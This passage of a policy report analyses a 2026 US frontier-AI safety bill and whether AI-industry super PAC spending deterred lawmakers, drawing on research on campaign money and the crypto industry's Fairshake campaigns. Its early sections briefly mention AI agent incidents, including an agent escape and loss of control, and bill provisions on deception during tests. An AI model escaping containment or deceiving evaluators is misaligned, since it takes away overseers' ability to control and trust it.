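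Much of the July text comes from existing state law. The casualty and damage thresholds, the 72-hour deadline, the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger and the exception for deception during tests match the amended RAISE Act or come very close. Leading the Future spent $8.15 million against a principal author of that act. A month after he lost, six members of Congress introduced the bill, which has many of the same provisions and much larger penalties.

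The sequence also suggests that the Manhattan primary did not frighten Congress. If it had, the sponsors would have had reason to weaken the draft or drop it, but they kept the audits and gave the Commerce Secretary power to suspend models. They may have felt safer than Alex Bores did because their bill overrides state laws, the change the network's donors most wanted.

The July bill narrowed preemption, probably in response to objections to the June draft. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Peters credited "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for the improved bill. A narrower clause also made more sense after the package was split, because the new bill dealt only with catastrophic risk.

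The agent incidents cannot have shaped much of the July text. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and the sponsors' summary, which has the same date in its file name, already lists loss of control as a reportable incident. Houchin used the escape to argue for the bill two days after the disclosure. The incidents had a clearer effect later. Subramanyam pushed for containment language in direct response to them, and they are the most likely reason Trahan's rewrite widened incident reporting.

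The origin of the provisions on recursive self-improvement is less obvious. Anthropic's views may have influenced them, since Dario Amodei had called in June for mandatory tests of models' ability to automate research. Any such influence would have come through policy argument, because the terms of Anthropic's gifts barred using the money in elections.

The election best explains the timing of floor preemption. Trahan needed a Republican partner while Republicans ran the House, and a bill without preemption would not have kept one. From January she will no longer need one. The pressure to protect state laws began in June, when state legislators and the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft, and the November result let her give them what they wanted.

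Campaign money could have had an indirect effect by helping to produce that Democratic majority, but the two networks accounted for a small share of the spending, and Leading the Future supported more Republicans than Democrats. Obernolte's reluctance over floor preemption is consistent with the group's support for him, but also with his earlier statements about a patchwork of state rules.

### Prospects

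Members tried to pass legislation before the new Congress. On 16 September Rep. Lori Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately, according to her office's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). A day later Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces of the package could be recombined for a floor vote in December. Saxena still described the three-year freeze as part of that package, so a recombined bill might have brought it back, though Trahan's rewrite made such a deal much less likely.

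Like the Risk Evaluation Act, H.R. 9925 will lapse in January unless it passes first. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. The senior Democrats on those committees, Frank Pallone and Zoe Lofgren, are also ex officio co-chairs of the Democrats' AI commission. Axios predicted in June that, if Democrats won the House, the party's own framework would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan bill as the main one. Moving to floor preemption makes it easier for Trahan's text to become all or much of that framework.

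The Senate is harder because Democrats will need Republican votes there, and floor preemption gives Republicans less reason to support the bill. Trahan could restore the July clause to win their votes, perhaps with an end date or a delay until the first verifiers start work. She would then have to persuade the Democrats who rejected the June draft.

President Trump could also veto the bill. He has called for a light national standard, and this version would add federal duties without removing the stricter state ones. If Trahan keeps the clause that makes emergency orders the only way to act against a model, the bill would also restrict Trump's freedom to do so, which his administration used against Anthropic in June. The companies may value that protection enough to lobby for the bill even without full preemption.

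## What research and the crypto precedent say about money and votes

By the end of November 2026, Congress had held no floor vote on mandatory testing of AI models, so nobody could check whether members who received AI money voted differently from the rest. Older research and the cryptocurrency industry's experience provide the best available indirect evidence.

Money could affect an AI bill by changing who wins seats, or by making legislators who have not been attacked too afraid to take up the subject. It could also get donors into the meetings where members and their staff decide what a bill contains, or change which issues Congress spends its time on. Researchers have studied these effects far less than the effect of donations on votes.

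### Gifts and roll-call votes

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why American campaigns attract so little money, given how much the government has to hand out. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) revisited his question with newer figures. Defence contractors gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. Only 4% of PAC contributions to congressional candidates came near the legal limit, though companies would have good reason to give more if contributions reliably bought votes.

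The three scholars reviewed nearly 40 studies of gifts and votes in Congress. In about three of four cases, gifts had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position. The scholars then ran their own test, using how often each House member voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, between 1978 and 1994. In a simple comparison between members, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs moved a member's score by at most two points out of 100, and an extra $50,000 from union PACs moved it by six. Changing the party of the district's representative moved it by more than 30.

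Even those small effects may not be real, because groups tend to give to members who already agree with them. When Ansolabehere and colleagues compared each member only with that member's own voting record in other years, the effect of contributions disappeared.

This is good evidence about capped gifts, but the AI networks' spending was not capped. In 2000, all PACs together spent about $20 million on independent expenditures. The two AI networks spent roughly $117 million in 2026, nearly six times as much before adjusting for inflation. Ansolabehere and colleagues explain most political giving as a form of participation, like giving to charity, since 21 million people gave an average of about $115 each. That explanation is plausible for those donors, but not for Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave Leading the Future $50 million and whose firm owns stakes in many AI companies.

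A study of floor votes would also miss the ways a member can help a donor earlier, by never drafting a bill or by leaving it in committee. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) reviews campaign gifts and lobbying alongside more opaque channels, including dark money, public advocacy and the mobilisation of employees. AI donors have used several of these channels.

### What adverts can change

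The most direct route, changing who wins elections, depends on whether adverts persuade voters. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. In each, a campaign contacted some voters and not others, and researchers compared how the two groups voted or said they would vote. In general elections, the average effect of mail, phone calls and doorstep visits was zero. Their best guess for television and online adverts was also zero, but they had less evidence for it.

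"The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections," a 2018 paper by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, estimates that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on which candidate people choose in general elections. Kalla and Broockman attribute this to party labels, which push voters towards their usual side, and to most voters having already heard the arguments they care about by election day. The experiments did find meaningful effects in primaries and ballot measures, where there are no party labels to guide voters. Contacting voters many months before a general election also had an effect at first, but it faded before the vote. The other exception was when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and opponents spent heavily on identifying the voters who would object to them.

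These results support Leading the Future's stated reason for preferring primaries. They also suggest that its roughly $10 million of general election spending won few votes, although much of that money probably went to the kinds of advert that the experiments covered least. In the Manhattan primary, they suggest that the effect of the network's early attacks on Alex Bores may have faded by June, but the network spent at least three-quarters of its money there after early March.

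### Who gets a meeting

Much of a bill's effect depends on its wording, such as whether officials may stop a model that poses a "serious" risk or only an "imminent" one. Members and their staff settle this wording in meetings. Michael Beckel of Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, says in WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) that spending of this kind "really helps shape who is at the table".

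In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested whether donors get more access to officials. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted House members to co-sponsor a ban on a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group asked 191 House offices, all of one party, to meet with about a dozen of its local members. Everyone it planned to bring had given to campaigns, but it told only a randomly chosen third of the offices. Emails to those offices called the visitors "local campaign donors", while emails to the rest called them "local constituents".

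| Most senior person who agreed to meet | Offices told "constituents" (127) | Offices told "donors" (64) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The label made little difference to whether an office agreed to a meeting, but it did affect who attended. If the label had no real effect, a gap as large as the one for members and chiefs of staff would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the percentages rest on only eight offices in the donor group and three in the other.

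The email did not say how much the visitors had given or to whom. A donor who has put millions into a super PAC, and whose name a member's staff already know, would probably get a better response. The result also means that a network can get a member's attention without spending on her, because she may hope for its money later or want to keep it from going to an opponent.

Access does not guarantee agreement, however. Only nine members co-sponsored the chemical bill during the experiment, with the same share in each group, and the bill never came to a vote. Another field experiment, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez's *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent public records requests to city governments in five states and found no advantage for donors. Its results are a weaker guide to Congress because the law generally requires cities to answer such requests,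 while members can refuse any meeting.

### The price of a threat

Interest groups can also influence candidates with money they never spend. Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, model an interest group whose contributions depend on what both candidates in a race promise. Suppose the group gives the stronger candidate $2,000 and warns that it will give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses its request. She then has as much reason to agree as if the group had given her $12,000. If she agrees, the group keeps the $10,000 and can use it to threaten someone else.

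They apply this to the sugar industry, whose 17 PACs gave House candidates $1.2 million in the 1998 election cycle. Eleven of the PACs had at least $10,000 in reserve, and each could have given that much to the opponent of any House winner, so every winner faced a possible $110,000 in contributions to her opponent. Across 435 seats, that comes to $48 million, about 40 times what the PACs gave. The PACs held only $800,000 in reserve, so they could not have carried out all these threats, but each member had to worry only about her own race.

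The evidence for Chamon and Kaplan's model is indirect. In House elections from 1984 to 1990, PACs that gave to both parties favoured candidates who won easily and very rarely gave to both sides of one race, as it predicts. Leading the Future's bipartisan list of favoured candidates looks similar. But a group that wanted only access would also give to likely winners, and Chamon and Kaplan admit that explicit threats are hard to document.

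They also predict that ending limits on independent spending would increase interest groups' influence. Large groups might even spend less, because the threat of spending alone would be enough.

Leading the Future's campaign against Bores, which cost about $8 million, shows how this could work for AI. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 lawmakers each think writing a strict AI bill would create a 5% chance of being the next target. Writing the bill would then expose each of them to an expected $400,000 of hostile spending (5% of $8 million). A lawmaker who treats a dollar spent against her as equivalent to a dollar taken from her campaign would give up as much in policy to avoid that threat as she would for a $400,000 contribution. That is 40 times what a corporate PAC may give her over a primary and a general election. Across all 100 lawmakers, the $8 million spent against Bores would create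 $40 million in expected hostile spending.

| Each lawmaker's fear of being next | Expected hostile spending, each | Total for 100 lawmakers | Attacks this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $80,000 | $8 million | 1 |
| 3% | $240,000 | $24 million | 3 |
| 5% | $400,000 | $40 million | 5 |

The last column shows how the network's budget limits the threat. If 100 lawmakers are each right to fear a 5% chance of being attacked, the network must be ready to pay for five more attacks. Leading the Future probably finished the election with about $25 million, enough for three. At a 1% chance, the total pressure equals what the network had already spent.

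The 5% must also count only the risk added by writing the bill. If the network is just as likely to attack a lawmaker anyway, she gains nothing by backing down. The network did not attack Bores's co-sponsor Micah Lasher, so the risk seems to fall mainly on lead authors. A threat like this could leave a bill without an author but change few votes.

The same fear looks much smaller when measured by the chance of losing a seat instead of by dollars. Suppose an $8 million attack would cut a lawmaker's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. A 5% risk of that attack lowers her chance by one point. A member who cares about AI safety would accept that, but one with only a mild interest might choose another subject.

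Chamon and Kaplan model a single interest group in general elections, but in 2026 two rival networks worked mostly in primaries. If a lawmaker expects Public First to match half of any attack, her $400,000 falls to $200,000. In Manhattan, Bores's supporters outspent his attackers by more than two to one, so the author of a future bill might even expect more spending for her than against her. The model also assumes that everyone knows the group's terms, so the group never has to carry out a threat. A new network has to prove that it is serious, which may have been the purpose of the $8 million.

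### Fairshake and Sherrod Brown

In 2024 Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, ran adverts against three House Democrats, Katie Porter, Jamaal Bowman and Cori Bush, in their primaries. All three lost, though pro-Israel groups spent far more than Fairshake against Bowman and Bush. Fairshake's main backers are the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

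Its largest target was Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and wanted to crack down on the use of crypto to fund terrorism and evade sanctions. He lost to the Republican Bernie Moreno by 50.2% to 46.4%. CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026) reports that the industry put $40 million behind Moreno. The Block's *Former Sen. Sherrod Brown defeats Jon Husted* (2026) puts Fairshake's spending at $12 million. The larger figure better fits a New York Times report, summarised in UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), that the industry had spent tens of millions.

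In July 2025 the crypto industry got its first major law, the GENIUS Act. It regulates stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. Fairshake became a model for other industries because an industry critic lost and a favorable law followed.

But the law could have passed even if Brown had won. Republicans held 53 Senate seats after the 2024 election. Without his seat, they would still have had 52, and a Republican would have taken over the Banking Committee. Fairshake's money could have mattered more if other Democrats supported the bill to avoid losing as he did, though they may also have thought the bill was reasonable.

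The industry's larger goal was the Clarity Act, which would set rules for digital asset markets. The House passed it in 2025, but it failed a procedural vote in the Senate in mid-September 2026, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Democratic sweep of Congress forces crypto lobby to rethink* (2026). Senate Democrats said they could not support a bill that let President Trump profit from crypto. They blocked it about seven weeks before an election, when Fairshake's threat should have been strongest. Their vote is the best evidence that the threat has limits once an issue divides the parties.

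Fairshake then committed $30 million against Brown, who was running for Ohio's other Senate seat. Brown was not in the Senate when it voted on the bill, so Fairshake was punishing his party through him. It eventually spent $56.5 million, and a fund backed by the Winklevoss twins, who founded the crypto exchange Gemini, added $7.5 million. Brown beat the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, 49.7% to 45.5% with 97.3% of the vote counted, according to CryptoPotato.

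The margin had moved eight points in Brown's favour since 2024. This fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaigns persuade very few people in general elections. It does not show that the adverts were useless, because most of the shift probably reflects a much better year for Democrats.

Brown's behaviour hints at some deterrence. During the campaign he told the New York Times that crypto "has a part, a role, in our economy", a milder line than he had taken as committee chairman. He also promised to take on the "crypto/data center crowd", so this was a change of tone at most. The Block reports that he could now chair the Agriculture Committee, which oversees digital assets, and that its sources thought he would be unlikely to introduce crypto legislation there. Jaret Seiberg of the research firm TD Cowen said after the vote that progress on the Clarity Act was unlikely for two years,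 citing Brown's win as a reason, according to Crypto Valley Journal.

Most of Fairshake's candidates won, as did most of Leading the Future's. UA.News' *Brown wins in Ohio despite $60 million in crypto industry spending* reported 29 wins in 34 races, with several others uncalled. Crypto groups spent an estimated $170 million to about $200 million in 2026, but their most important bill still failed.

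### Where the AI networks differ

As the Campaign Legal Center argues, the AI donors closely copied Fairshake's methods, including its adverts about subjects other than crypto. Craig Murphy, a Texas Republican consultant quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), said that Leading the Future was "trying to be helpful in a campaign" instead of always discussing its own issue.

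That approach works best when voters have no strong view of the issue, and probably few had one about stablecoins. A Pew Research Center poll cited by the Los Angeles Times found that 58% of American adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. Opponents can therefore use AI money against a candidate who accepts it, as happened in several 2026 races.

Fairshake also had no rival of comparable size in 2024, whereas Leading the Future faced one within months of its launch. This weakens Leading the Future's threat more than any difference in public opinion does, because state legislators need money to pay for adverts, which a rival group can provide and favourable polls can't.

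The crypto threat was also larger, since Fairshake spent more against Brown in 2026 than Leading the Future spent on the whole election. Brown's return shows the risk of attacking a politician who may come back to office resenting the attack.

The two industries also want different things from Congress. Crypto companies wanted federal rules under which they could do business, and in 2025 both parties were willing to write some. Leading the Future's donors mainly want Congress to take away states' power to regulate AI. Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties opposed that in 2025, and no super PAC can easily threaten all of them. If preemption becomes a partisan dispute, as the Clarity Act did, 41 senators can block it no matter how many candidates the network has helped elect.

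### Signs that lawmakers were deterred

There are several ways to check Sacha Haworth's view that Leading the Future's real aim was to frighten legislators.

Members of Congress kept introducing strict bills such as the FRONTIER Act after Bores lost, which rules out a large, general retreat. Fear of super PAC spending may still have stopped some members from sponsoring bills, and the summer's AI agent incidents could have hidden that effect by giving others a new reason to act.

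Deterrence should also be strongest among members about to face voters. Of the six senators who led the main proposals on testing, shutdowns and liability, only Mark Warner was up for election in 2026. A third of the Senate was on the ballot, so two of the six would be expected by chance, and the difference is very weak evidence of deterrence. All House members face voters every two years, and several sponsored strict bills anyway.

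State legislatures offer a better test because they have far more legislators and bills to compare. A researcher could count bills on frontier models before and after November 2025, when Leading the Future named Bores as a target, both in the states where it planned to start (New York, California, Illinois and Ohio) and elsewhere. A fall in those four states relative to the others would suggest deterrence, especially if it was largest among legislators planning to run for Congress. The sessions that open in early 2027 will be the first since the network's full record became public.

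An experiment would be even more convincing. Researchers could ask state legislators whether they would sponsor a testing bill, after reminding some of them, chosen at random, what Leading the Future had spent against Bores. They could tell another group both that and what Public First had spent to support him. Comparing the answers would show how much a rival network reduces the threat of opposition spending, though legislators may not act as they say they would in a survey.

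The simplest proof that the money influenced lawmakers would be a direct statement, such as an email in which a member's staff advise against a bill because of the network. The main news accounts of the midterms quote critics, donors and consultants on whether the money scared anyone, but they don't quote any lawmaker who says it scared her. The lack of such quotes is weak evidence either way, because few politicians would admit to being scared. Former members and staff can speak more freely, and some left office only after this election.
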